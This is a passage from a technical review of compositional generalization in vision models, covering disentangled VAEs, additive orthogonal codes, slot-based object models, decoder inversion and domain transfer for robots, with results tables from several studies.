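On Shapes3D, the error rose about thirtyfold for the pill-shaped objects and less than sixfold for the floors and walls. When the model learned c instead of using fixed values, the error for floors and walls rose only from 5.1 to 6.4. The gap is smaller on MPI3D, possibly because the object fills little of the image, but the reconstructions show the same pattern. The models often replaced the withheld cylinders with another shape, but they accurately reconstructed objects on the unfamiliar background.

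Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the factors interact. Floor colour and wall colour control separate pixels, so a network can learn each mapping separately without learning how the two combine. Shape and position control the same pixels, because whether a pixel is white depends on whether it falls inside the outline of that shape at that position. The early demonstration using the room with the pink floor and blue ceiling may have worked because its factors don't interact.

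Another possible explanation is that shape is a category, which a continuous coordinate represents poorly. Montero and colleagues therefore tried CascadeVAE, a model with both discrete and continuous coordinates, but it also failed to place squares on the right.

Success also depends on which combinations are withheld, not only on whether the factors interact. Horizontal and vertical position affect the same pixels, yet a VAE trained on images of a single circle could draw it in a central patch left out of training, with error rising only from 116 to 158. When the withheld patch was in a corner, the error rose from 114 to 4,313. Interpolation may be enough for the central patch because it has training examples on every side. It was no longer enough when the images contained two shapes and only one of them was missing from the centre during training.

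### Do better-separated codes fail less?

Researchers still disagree about the link between disentanglement and recombination. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls it an open topic of debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes it as unclear.

These failures also occur in models other than VAEs. Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches, covering a wider range of training methods and network designs. According to Montero and colleagues, those approaches had moderate success on some artificial data sets, such as Shapes3D, but did significantly worse on more realistic images and in harder conditions.

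Mahon and colleagues measured recognition instead of reconstruction, so their test did not use the decoder. They withheld every image with a particular combination of shape and size, such as the smallest squares, and trained a model on the rest. They then trained a small neural network to predict the factors from the model's codes for the training images, and tested it on the withheld ones. The table gives its accuracy in percent, adjusted so that guessing scores 0. MTD is a disentangling method that trains on labels for all the factors.

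| Images | Factor | β-VAE, random test images | β-VAE, unseen combinations | MTD, random test images | MTD, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 82.4 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| dSprites | Size | 66.2 | 61.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | Shape | 96.3 | 33.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | Size | 96.9 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| MPI3D | Shape | 90.5 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 23.3 |
| MPI3D | Size | 77.4 | 3.7 | 95.0 | 0.0 |

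The β-VAE often preserves one factor of an unseen combination and loses the other. On dSprites, size is almost as easy to read as usual, but shape is lost. On MPI3D, the reverse is true. Accuracy for both factors together was 0% on dSprites, 15% on Shapes3D and 2% on MPI3D. The fully supervised method did best on random test images and worst on unseen combinations, perhaps because it learned from its labels that certain shapes and sizes never go together.

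The small network that reads the codes could have learned the same false rule, even from a perfectly disentangled code. Mahon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a linear classifier, which they thought could not learn such a rule, and it generally did even worse. But this doesn't fully rule out the problem, because removing the smallest squares makes squares larger on average in the training data, and a linear classifier can learn that association.

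Mahon and colleagues also found that models with higher disentanglement scores tended to do better on unseen combinations. Across all three data sets, the correlation was 0.57 for MIG, 0.46 for DCI Disentanglement and 0.85 for their own new score, which measures how accurately a classifier can read each factor from a single coordinate. This contradicts the 2021 study by Montero and colleagues, which found no relationship. Mahon and colleagues attribute the difference to their more direct measure of the encoder and their larger selection of models and scores. But their comparison covers only six models, so one or two of them could account for much of the correlation. Better-separated codes may fail less, but they still fail most of the time. The best model on Shapes3D, which was partly supervised, reached only 30% for shape and size together.

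Xu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2022. They found that VAEs did badly on unseen combinations and that better disentanglement went with worse results. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reuses their test and describes how it works. The test splits the images at random, with a tenth for training and the rest for testing. A linear model then learns to predict the factors from the frozen code with 500 labels.

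Yang and colleagues got much better results by giving each factor a vector instead of a single number. On Shapes3D, this raised the accuracy of a β-TCVAE from 47% to 98%, while its DCI Disentanglement fell from 0.65 to 0.31. They attribute the improvement to the fact that a wider code can carry more information.

Unlike a test with a missing range, a random split leaves training examples scattered throughout the space of combinations, so interpolation can help. One of the linear models, ridge regression, also cannot benefit from having the factors aligned with the coordinates, as Yang and colleagues showed with artificial codes made from the true factor values. R² is the share of variance in the factors that the linear model explains on unseen combinations.

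| Artificial code | DCI Disentanglement | R² |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True factors, mixed by a random matrix | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| True factors, rescaled and shifted differently for training and test images | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Mixed, with the same kind of change between training and test | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Mixing the factors did almost no harm, but changing the code between training and test images did a lot, even when the factors stayed perfectly separate. Success on this test depends on consistency, meaning that an encoder represents "square" the same way whether or not the rest of the combination is familiar. Encoder errors are failures of consistency. A disentanglement score computed on training images doesn't measure this consistency, which may partly explain why studies disagree about whether the scores predict success.

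### A decoder that receives the true coordinates

Even with consistent codes, decoders would still make errors. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies these errors in a very simple setting. A decoder receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to draw a blurry spot there in an image of N by N pixels. The training positions form a square ring, so training includes every value of x and every value of y, but not the many pairs in the middle.

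The networks drew the spot correctly on the ring but drew several spots for positions well inside the middle. This happened whether they received the coordinates as two numbers or as two longer vectors, one for x and one for y. Liang and colleagues traced the failure through the network.

1. The input is perfectly disentangled, because separate units carry x and y.
2. Later layers mix the two. For each layer, Liang and colleagues calculated 1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|). Here g_xy is the dot product of two vectors that describe how the layer's activations change with x and with y, while g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of those vectors. The result is 1 if x and y change the activations in perpendicular directions, and it can fall as low as 0.5. It fell gradually with depth. The layers also distorted the space of positions, especially in the untrained middle.
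3. For an untrained position, the network's output is approximately D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y). D is the decoder, and x̄ and ȳ are averages of the encoded training values. The network in effect adds together remembered images that share the requested x and remembered images that share the requested y.
4. The sum contains several spots. On a grid 28 pixels wide, for instance, a request for (14, 14) might produce spots at (14, 5), (14, 23), (5, 14) and (23, 14). Each is right in one coordinate and wrong in the other.

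The network uses x and y separately, but it combines them with "or" although the task requires "and". Liang and colleagues express this as a similarity between positions, κ_x + κ_y − κ_x κ_y, where κ_x is 1 if the x values match and 0 otherwise, and κ_y does the same for y. This similarity is 1 if either coordinate matches, whereas the product κ_x κ_y alone would be 1 only if both matched.

### Repairs to the decoder

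Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the decoder combine the coordinates correctly. One is to change the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y has its own learned N-by-N pattern, the same size as the output image. The network then has to express each coordinate in pixel space before combining them. To keep the patterns simple, one penalty pushes them towards low-rank matrices, which are built from a few basic components, and another discourages components that single out individual positions. With both penalties, the patterns became stripes, such as a band of pixels at x = 14, and the network could draw spots in the untrained region, even when that region was a corner.

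Without the penalties, the new architecture had the lowest error on the training region and the highest outside it. The low-rank penalty alone helped only slightly. The other penalty alone helped much more but raised the error on the training region. Using both penalties worked best.

The other repair changes only the training data. Liang and colleagues added images of single stripes, each showing one value of x or one value of y. A network trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes when given a new pair of coordinates. When the training data also included a small number of spots, all outside the withheld region, the network drew spots inside that region. Its early layers then represented stripes, and its later layers picked out the point where they crossed, so the output matched both coordinates rather than either one.

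Adding stripes to the training data also greatly reduced the number of images needed. To place 90% of spots correctly, a network trained only on spots needed a number of images that grew roughly as N³, where N is the image width. A network trained on both needed about 9N images (2N stripes and 7N spots). Doubling the image width therefore requires about eight times as many images with spots alone, but only about twice as many when stripes are included.

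Both repairs depend on showing each factor by itself in the image. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but it is hard to imagine a picture that shows "square" without a size and a position. Liang and colleagues tested their methods only on this toy problem and don't claim that they will work everywhere.

Separating factors on the training images therefore does not ensure that an encoder will keep them separate on new combinations, or that later layers will combine them correctly. Both require a further constraint on how the factors interact. Models that represent whole objects provide part of this constraint. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that one such model handles whole ranges of combinations missing from training but still performs poorly on shapes in unseen rotations.

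## Which structures do support unseen combinations

Disentangled VAEs and their decoders mostly fail on factor combinations withheld from training, even when they separate the factors almost perfectly on the training images. Researchers have had more success with codes that give each factor its own direction, codes that give each object its own vector, and decoders run backwards to interpret a new image.

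### One direction per factor

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a code must look like if simple models trained on some combinations are to succeed on all of them. They considered a fixed encoder with linear probes on top, and set three requirements:

- **Divisibility**: for every combination of values, there is some region of the code space that the probes assign to it.
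- **Transferability**: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify every combination correctly.
- **Stability**: probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

A two-number code is enough to show what these requirements imply. Suppose an encoder produces the following codes, and a colour probe trains on only the first three images.

| Image | Code |
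|---|---|
| Blue disc | (1, 1) |
| Red disc | (3, 2) |
| Blue square | (0, 3) |
| Red square (withheld) | (2, 4) |

Changing blue to red adds (2, 1) to the code of either shape, and changing a disc to a square adds (−1, 2) in either colour. These two steps are perpendicular, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The widest-margin boundary between the red and blue training images uses the score 2a + b, where (a, b) is the code. Both blue images score 3 and the red disc scores 8, so the threshold is halfway between them, at 5.5. The red square also scores 8, so the probe correctly classifies it as red. Withholding any other image instead would give the same boundary.

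Now suppose that changing a disc to a square adds (−2, 1), which is not perpendicular to (2, 1). The blue square moves to (−1, 2) and the red square to (1, 3). The probe trained on the same three images keeps the same scoring rule and threshold, but the red square now scores 5, so the probe classifies it as blue. If the blue disc is withheld instead, the threshold drops to 2.5 and the probe classifies the blue disc as red. The factors still combine by exact addition, but ordinary training no longer finds a boundary that works for all four images.

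The theorem of Uselis and colleagues generalises this example to k factors with two values each. The probes are linear, and gradient descent trains them with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. A permitted training set contains either 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or only k + 1, namely a starting combination and k others that each change one factor. With ten factors, that is 513 of the 1,024 combinations, or 11. If the probes meet the three requirements for every set of one of these kinds, the code z for a combination c must have the form

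z_c = u₁,c₁ + u₂,c₂ + … + u_k,c_k,

with one vector for each value of each factor, and the difference between the two vectors of one factor must be perpendicular to the difference for any other factor. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent, given enough time, approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Stability then forces all the training codes to lie equally far from that boundary, so changing any other factor can't move a code towards it or away from it. The converse also holds in this setting: a code of this form is sufficient for success on unseen combinations.

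Being able to read every factor with a linear probe is a weaker property. Uselis and colleagues constructed codes from which linear probes recover every factor's value in every combination, even though sums of one vector per value explain as little as 32% of the variation in the codes. Without stability, some codes can lie so close to a boundary that a probe retrained on other combinations would misclassify them.

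They also proved that k factors need at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has. For example, two dimensions are too few for three two-valued factors, because three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions and the factors have eight combinations. The minimum rises if each probe may give only two scores, one for a match and one for a mismatch. Six factors with ten values each then need 55 dimensions instead of six.

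This theorem gives a reason for the linear representation hypothesis, the widely held idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their internal codes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. The version that follows from the theorem doesn't require one coordinate per factor, only one direction, or a subspace if the factor has more than two values. The symmetry-based definition relaxes the requirement in much the same way. The rotated code of the small images therefore meets this requirement, even though its MIG is zero. So aligned coordinates have no advantage over rotated ones for generalising to new combinations with ordinary linear probes.

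The theorem has a narrow scope. It requires identical probabilities after retraining, which real models can only approximate, and it treats the encoder as fixed. It describes the code a successful system must have, but not how to train an encoder that produces it.

### How close pretrained encoders come

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely existing encoders fit this description. They tested the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match images with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. For each value of each factor, they averaged the codes of all images with that value. They then added the averages for each image's values and calculated how much of the variation in the codes these sums explained. Before this calculation, they removed information unrelated to the known factors and rescaled the codes so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the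 result.

On dSprites, MPI3D and a set of rendered animals called PUG-Animal, scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means a perfect sum. Random baselines scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and every trained model beat the baseline for its data set. The directions for different factors were also close to perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones) was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Directions within the same factor had a similarity of about 0.54.

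Encoders with higher scores also did better on new combinations. The team trained linear probes on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others, and accuracy rose with the encoder's score on all three data sets. This held for much smaller and larger training shares, though the relationship flattened where most models were already near 100% accuracy.

This fits the theory, but it is a correlation between encoders that also differ in size and training. The combinations were withheld only from the probes, and the encoders had already trained on huge image collections that may have included similar ones. The experiment therefore shows that additive codes are associated with easier reuse of what an encoder has learned, but not whether the encoder itself could handle a combination it had never processed.

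### How many combinations a network must see

In an earlier study, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also controlled the encoder's training. They trained image classifiers from scratch to recognise two factors at once, such as colour and shape. Each factor had n values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other factor. With n = 3 and k = 2, the training data included six of the nine combinations. The networks recognised these six almost perfectly but did much worse on the other three. On coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%.

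More images of the same combinations helped little. In a harder version with one partner per value, making the training set four times larger still left accuracy 60 to 80% lower on unseen combinations. More values and more combinations helped much more, and the codes changed along with the accuracy:

| Share of combinations in training | State of the code | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
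| Up to about 10% | Factors hard to read even with a probe trained on every combination | Near chance |
| About 25–75% | Factors readable, but only partly additive | 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | Sums explain over 80% of the variation, directions nearly perpendicular | Above 90% on most data sets |

These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the version of each network that was most accurate on the test combinations. They did this to find out what the networks could achieve under favourable conditions.

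Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value are enough if the code for each combination is already an exact sum of its values' vectors, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, a learner could train on 20 pairs and generalise to the other 80. The training pairs have to link all the values together, because if two groups of colours and shapes never mixed, the relation between the groups would be unknown. The vectors don't have to be perpendicular, because the learner can work them out from the known sums.

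An additive code needs very few combinations to support unseen ones, but a network trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing most combinations. Pretraining closed part of this gap. When the researchers recovered the vectors of pretrained encoders from two combinations per value, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor in every data set. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on properties such as shape and size, but neither was reliable on everything. Even large collections have few or no examples of many combinations, such as "melted apple" in LAION-400M's 400 million captioned images.

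Accuracy on unseen combinations also depends on how close they are to the training combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* describes more than 5,000 training runs on six data sets. The runs varied how many factor values a test image shared with its nearest training image, while keeping the amount and variety of training data fixed. Accuracy was usually higher when the images shared more values. Using a separate network for each factor directly discourages the model from memorising combinations, but it increases the number of parameters by 600%. The paper's Attribute Invariant Network adds only 16% more parameters and improves accuracy by 23.43% over standard networks.

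### Keeping properties with their objects

A sum of factor vectors describes one object well but can fail for two. A scene with a red square and a blue disc would have the code red + square + blue + disc, and so would a scene with a blue square and a red disc. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that an idealised version of CLIP's code space has this problem, which researchers call the binding problem.

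The real CLIP does better than that. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes matched properties to objects with an accuracy of about 0.9 for images of two objects, falling to around 0.6 for crowded scenes. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) traces this to codes that are approximately sums of whole-object vectors. But CLIP has no simple rule for building the vector for "red square" from "red" and "square". It in effect memorises each object, so its binding does not extend to unseen objects. Among the models trained for comparison, the ones that did generalise used multiplication as well as addition to combine concepts.

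*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* builds multiplication into the network using tensor product representations (TPRs), an idea from 1990. Each factor has a role vector r, each value has a filler vector f, and the code of an object is the sum of the products r ⊗ f over its factors. If the role vectors are (1, 0) for colour and (0, 1) for shape, the code is a table with the colour's filler vector in the first row and the shape's in the second. Multiplying the table by a role vector retrieves the corresponding row.

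Because the role vectors are perpendicular, this code has the geometry of the 2026 theorem. It is a sum with one term per factor, and differences in one factor are perpendicular to differences in another. Adding several tables would still make the two scenes above indistinguishable, so the network's memory stores M = O₁ ⊗ O₁ + O₂ ⊗ O₂ + …, the sum of each object's code multiplied by itself. These products record which properties occur in the same object. To find the shape of the yellow object, the network matches "colour: yellow" against the memory, retrieves the codes of yellow objects, and reads the shape row.

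The test was a version of the composition task from the previous section, in which a network must transfer one property from one object to another. The training data left out red squares, squares on the right, or large objects on the right. One layer of TPR-Attention had lower error on the withheld combinations than one layer of ordinary attention or a small residual network.

It kept this advantage when factors interacted, but the interaction was mild. The experimenters added an entry to the code that held, for example, the sum of size and position, which is much simpler than the way shape and position jointly determine an object's pixels. They also supplied the factors by hand, so the experiment involved no images. It shows that explicit binding helps once the factors are available, but another network would have to extract them.

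### One vector per object

Object-centric models handle binding at an earlier stage. The most common design, Slot Attention, gives each image a small set of vectors called slots. Over several rounds, the slots compete for parts of the image so that, ideally, each describes one object. The properties of a red square and a blue disc then stay separate because they are in different slots.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps with new objects. The researchers rendered scenes in the style of three artificial visual worlds: CLEVRTex, with textured solids; Super-CLEVR, with vehicles made of parts; and MOVi-C, with more realistic objects. In CLEVRTex, shape, size and material define 192 possible objects. The researchers reserved a fifth for testing and allowed 80%, 40% or 20% of all objects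 in the easy, medium and hard training sets, so the hard set has only about 38 kinds of object. Super-CLEVR has so many combinations that they used 10%, 5% and 1% instead. Each training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image, and a transformer learned to answer the questions from the image code.

The table compares DINOv2, which represents an image as 256 vectors of 384 numbers, to a slot version that compresses those into seven vectors of 256 numbers. Accuracies are percentages on scenes of withheld objects, and changes are in percentage points.

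| World and training set | DINOv2, 2-layer transformer | Change with slots | DINOv2, 5-layer transformer | Change with slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | +7.0 | 85.4 | −2.9 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | +12.3 | 70.3 | +3.0 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | +5.6 | 55.4 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | −0.3 | 68.1 | −3.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | +1.6 | 63.0 | −2.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | +1.2 | 51.7 | +0.4 |
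| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | +1.0 | 60.0 | −0.8 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | +1.1 | 56.0 | −0.4 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | +1.6 | 54.0 | 0.0 |

Slots helped in eight of nine cases with the smaller transformer, though the large gains were all in CLEVRTex. Most of the advantage disappeared with the larger transformer, and DINOv2 did better in five cases. A larger transformer can apparently do much of the grouping that slots provide.

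Kapl and colleagues also compared codes of equal size, by training an attention layer to reduce DINOv2's output to seven vectors. The slots beat this reduced version in all nine cases with the smaller transformer and in seven with the larger one, so their advantage doesn't come only from being a shorter code. DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much downstream computation to match the slots on the easy Super-CLEVR set, and on the hard set it didn't match them even with three times as much. Slots also tended to do better with fewer images.

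For these comparisons, the researchers trained a separate slot model on each training set but used an existing pretrained DINOv2 model. Some of the slots' advantage may come from this extra training on the relevant kind of image. The downstream figures don't include the computation used for that training.

The most revealing test gave a transformer, called the oracle, the true properties of every visible object instead of a learned code. It answered almost every question about familiar objects correctly. On the withheld objects, it scored close to 100% after training on the easy CLEVRTex set but below 80% after training on the hard set. Because no encoder could have supplied better information, the problem was how the transformer had learned to use it, which worked for the 38 or so objects in its training scenes but not for others.

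Perfect separation of objects and properties is therefore not enough if the later network is trained on too few combinations. Learned codes scored about 55% in the same setting, much worse than the oracle, so better encoders would still help. More varied training data would help both the encoder and the later network. Nearly all the models did at least as well with 16,384 images from the easy set as with 40,000 from the medium set.

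Slots separate objects, but not necessarily the properties of each object. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) combine slots with additive directions in *LinSlot*. Their model first finds the objects, then splits each slot into blocks for properties such as colour and shape, and requires the slot to be approximately the sum of one vector per block. Adding the same vector to an object's slot then turns it from red to blue, whatever its shape. They prove that, once the slots are fixed, the blocks are identifiable up to shifts and reordering, under certain conditions on the model and the number of values per property. The method improved DCI scores over earlier slot-based models and allowed edits to individual objects.

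### Learning a decoder and inverting it

A program can interpret a new image by searching for the code from which a learned decoder reproduces that image, instead of relying on an encoder. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) argues that constraining a decoder to handle unseen combinations is easier than constraining an encoder to do so.

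Suppose that an image were simply the sum of a contribution from an animal and a contribution from the background. Three images would then determine a fourth:

penguin in desert = penguin in snow + camel in desert − camel in snow.

This is the same arithmetic as for the additive codes, applied to pixels. Real animals hide part of the background, so Brady and colleagues also allow limited polynomial interactions between the parts. Earlier work had proved that knowing such a generator on suitable training combinations determines it on all the others.

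In the additive case, the rule requires a decoder f to satisfy ∂²f/∂zₖ∂zₗ = 0 for any two different parts zₖ and zₗ of the code. For example, changing the animal must change the pixels in the same way whatever the background. The condition has the same form everywhere, and a programmer can apply it to unseen combinations because their codes are new pairings of known parts.

An encoder must compute the inverse, for which no such simple condition exists. Possible images fill only a thin surface within the space of all pixel patterns, and the decoder's rule constrains the inverse only along that surface. Brady and colleagues prove that, beyond that constraint, the inverse's first and second derivatives at a point can be almost anything, provided the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of values in the code. A code of ten values would need only 1,000 pixel values, fewer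 than a small photograph has. Imposing the right rule on an encoder would require knowing the shape of the surface around images that nobody has yet seen. The researchers present this as formal support for the older conjecture that generalising from cause to effect is easier than generalising from effect to cause.

They tested the idea on photorealistic renderings of two animals against a background, with 32 kinds of animal, ten backgrounds and five textures. A prediction counted as correct only if it got every label for an image right. The table shows the accuracy of encoders trained from scratch, all of which scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations.

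| Withheld combinations | Encoders trained on labels | Encoder trained with a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with backgrounds | Below 0.01% | 7.9% |
| Animals with textures | 53–65% | 56% |
| Pairs of animals | 96–98% | 99.9% |

Pairs of animals were easy, probably because the animals never overlap in these images. Floor and wall colours were easy for VAEs for a similar reason.

Brady and colleagues then used the decoder in two ways. In generative replay, they shuffled the slots of training images, used the decoder to generate images of the new combinations, and trained the encoder to recover the slots from those images. This raised accuracy on new backgrounds to 83.4%. In gradient-based search, the encoder produces an initial code for each test image, which is then adjusted in small steps to bring the decoder's output closer to the image. Search produced further gains on backgrounds,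 though an extra term that favoured codes the classifier would label confidently also helped somewhat.

The exact mathematical constraint mattered less than the theory might suggest, since a more flexible decoder with slots still reached 78.5% after replay. Dividing the code into parts did seem to matter, because a convolutional decoder without slots gained much less from search than the slot-based one.

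A decoder isn't strictly necessary either. Encoders built on DINOv2 or SigLIP2 did well on new combinations without one, after pretraining on far more images. Replay achieves something similar with less data by generating the missing combinations, which makes the training set more diverse. Search is slow, taking about five seconds per image on the researchers' hardware at 750 steps for each batch of 32 images.

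Replay also works only for parts that have separate slots. Each slot in this model holds a whole animal, including its texture, so shuffling slots can put a penguin in the desert but can't produce a blue elephant. Search improved accuracy on unseen textures, but by less than replay and search together improved it on backgrounds. Combining two properties of the same object, which VAEs failed to do for squares in the right half of the image, remains the harder problem.

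## Transfer to new domains and from simulation to robots

A new domain often includes factor values that were absent from training, not just new combinations of familiar ones. For example, the lighting may differ from that in every training image, or a model trained in simulation may encounter the reflections and shadows in a real camera's images. Machine learning normally assumes that future data will resemble the training data. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, calls greater scale a viable short-term answer when that assumption fails, but explores giving models the same structure as the world they describe instead.

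### Changes to one mechanism

The case for disentangled representations starts from an idea in a 2012 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues, who assumed that the mechanisms behind the data contain no information about one another. One mechanism can then change while the others stay the same. In a 2021 overview, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf and colleagues also expected that a change of domain would usually affect only a few mechanisms. A model whose parts match the mechanisms would have to relearn only the parts that changed.

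Suppose a camera in a workshop photographs objects of ten shapes under ten levels of light, and shape and light are independent. A disentangled model stores separately how often each shape occurs, how often each light level occurs, and how shape and light together produce an image. Moving the camera outdoors changes only how often each light level occurs, so the model has to relearn nine numbers (the tenth follows because the frequencies add up to 1). A model that stores one frequency for each of the 100 combinations of shape and light has to relearn 99.

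Bengio and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019 about a cause and its effect. When only the frequencies of the cause change, a model that predicts the effect from the cause should adapt from fewer examples than one that predicts the cause from the effect. They proposed using the speed of adaptation to find out which variable is the cause.

Neither count applies directly to an encoder, because an encoder infers causes from effects. Moving from simulation to a real camera may also change many mechanisms at once. Most of the experiments don't measure relearning. They freeze the encoder, train a model on its output in one domain, and test that model in another without further training.

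### Which part of the system meets the new values

Suppose a robot has to pick up squares and leave discs. One encoder outputs the shape (1 for a square, −1 for a disc) and the light level. A second encoder outputs shape + light and shape − light. The robot learns its rule at light level 2 and then must work at level 5.

| Image | Disentangled code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Square, light level 2 | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
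| Disc, light level 2 | (−1, 2) | (1, −3) |
| Square, light level 5 | (1, 5) | (6, −4) |
| Disc, light level 5 | (−1, 5) | (4, −6) |

As with scarce labels, the benefit of separate coordinates depends on the learner. With the disentangled code, a learner that compares one number with a threshold, such as a small decision tree, can only check whether the first number is above 0, and this rule still works at level 5. With the mixed code, it could check whether the first number is above 2. That rule is correct during training, but at level 5 both objects pass, so the robot picks up the disc too. A linear model with the widest margin would check whether the sum of the two mixed numbers is above 0, which works at both light levels.

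This works only if the encoder handles level 5 correctly. If it trained only on levels 1 to 3, it might give an overexposed square the code (−0.2, 3). The robot would then leave the square, because the first number is below 0. Disentanglement doesn't prevent this error, just as it didn't prevent the VAEs from misreading squares in unfamiliar positions, because training constrains the code only for images like those in the training set.

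### DARLA

Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, tested the idea with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their system works in three stages:

1. A β-VAE learns to encode unlabelled frames from the environment.
2. With the encoder frozen, the agent learns a policy, a rule that turns codes into actions, in a source domain.
3. The agent uses that policy in a target domain without further training.

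In the first task, set in the 3D game environment DeepMind Lab, the agent had 60 seconds to collect objects. It gained a point for each can or balloon and lost one for each hat or cake. During policy training, balloons and cakes appeared in both a green and a pink room, but cans and hats appeared only in the green one. The test put cans and hats in the pink room. The encoder had already trained on every type of object in every room, so these combinations were new only to the policy, which had trained with these objects and with the pink room, but not together.

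The second task was to move a robot arm's hand as close as possible to an object. The researchers trained the policy in simulation, then tested it on the real arm and in a changed simulation with new object colours and mostly new camera positions. In this task, the images were unfamiliar to the encoder too. But every new colour was fairly close to some of the training colours, which covered the whole range except for small gaps around ten held-out colours. The real arm was a harder test because the simulator left out shadows, reflections and multiple light sources, and only approximated the physics.

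The paper reports that DARLA's median gain over the baseline agents in the target domain, across tasks and learning algorithms, was 270%, but it also gives the figure as 2.7 times, which would be a gain of 170%. DARLA also did significantly better than versions of itself that used an entangled β-VAE or a denoising autoencoder as the encoder, even though all three encoders trained on the same frames. But its performance in the source domain was somewhat lower, roughly 20% below agents that could adjust their encoders to the task. When the researchers let DARLA's encoder adjust, transfer became much worse with one learning algorithm, A3C, but stayed very good with another, DQN, and they did not explain the difference.

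The entangled encoders kept more information than DARLA's disentangled ones, which used a much larger β. For the arm, β was 175 in the disentangled model and 1 in the entangled one, and the disentangled model used only 8 of its 32 coordinates while the entangled one used all of them. So extra information can't explain DARLA's lead, but its tight bottleneck might, if it discarded details that differ between domains. Testing an entangled encoder with equally little information would have separated the effect of the bottleneck from that of disentanglement, but the study didn't include one.

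Higgins and colleagues also varied β to produce encoders with different degrees of disentanglement, and found a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and performance in the pink room. However, they measured disentanglement by training linear classifiers to recognise the room and the object on some combinations and testing them on others, so a rotated code would score just as well. The correlation shows that policies transfer better when the factors remain easy to read in new combinations. This is plausible, but it is little evidence of whether each factor needs its own coordinate.

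### Five changes of domain for a robot finger

A larger study tested factor values that were new to the predictor separately from values that were new to the encoder. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, rendered a million images of a robot finger and a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. The factors are the angles of the finger's three joints and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. Unlike in dSprites, the factors are not fully independent, because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. The finger can also hide part of the cube. The images cover about 0.065% of the 1.52 billion feasible combinations. The researchers also took 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

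Researchers trained 1,080 VAEs on simulated images with cubes in eight colours. Half of the models learned from single images without supervision. The other half learned with weak supervision, from pairs of images that differed in exactly one unlabelled factor. Only the weakly supervised models learned well-disentangled codes, and 29% of these models had a DCI Disentanglement score above 0.99.

The researchers then trained gradient-boosted trees and neural networks with two hidden layers to recover the factors from the frozen codes, and tested these predictors on different images. They left colour out of the error because it was the factor that changed.

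| Predictor trained on | Predictor tested on | Familiar to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | The seven other colours | Yes | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| Four neighbouring colours | The other four | Yes | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| Every second colour | The colours in between | Yes | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
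| All eight colours | Four new colours | No | Weaker, but still present for trees |
| All eight colours | Real photographs | No | Minor at best |

When the encoder had been trained on the colours, predictors using the most disentangled codes had very low errors in nearly all cases. The difference between the trees and the neural network fits the example with the squares and discs. On an entangled code, trees can easily rely on a number that partly encodes colour. A neural network with enough data can learn to undo the mixing, and it showed a clear benefit only when disentanglement was very high.

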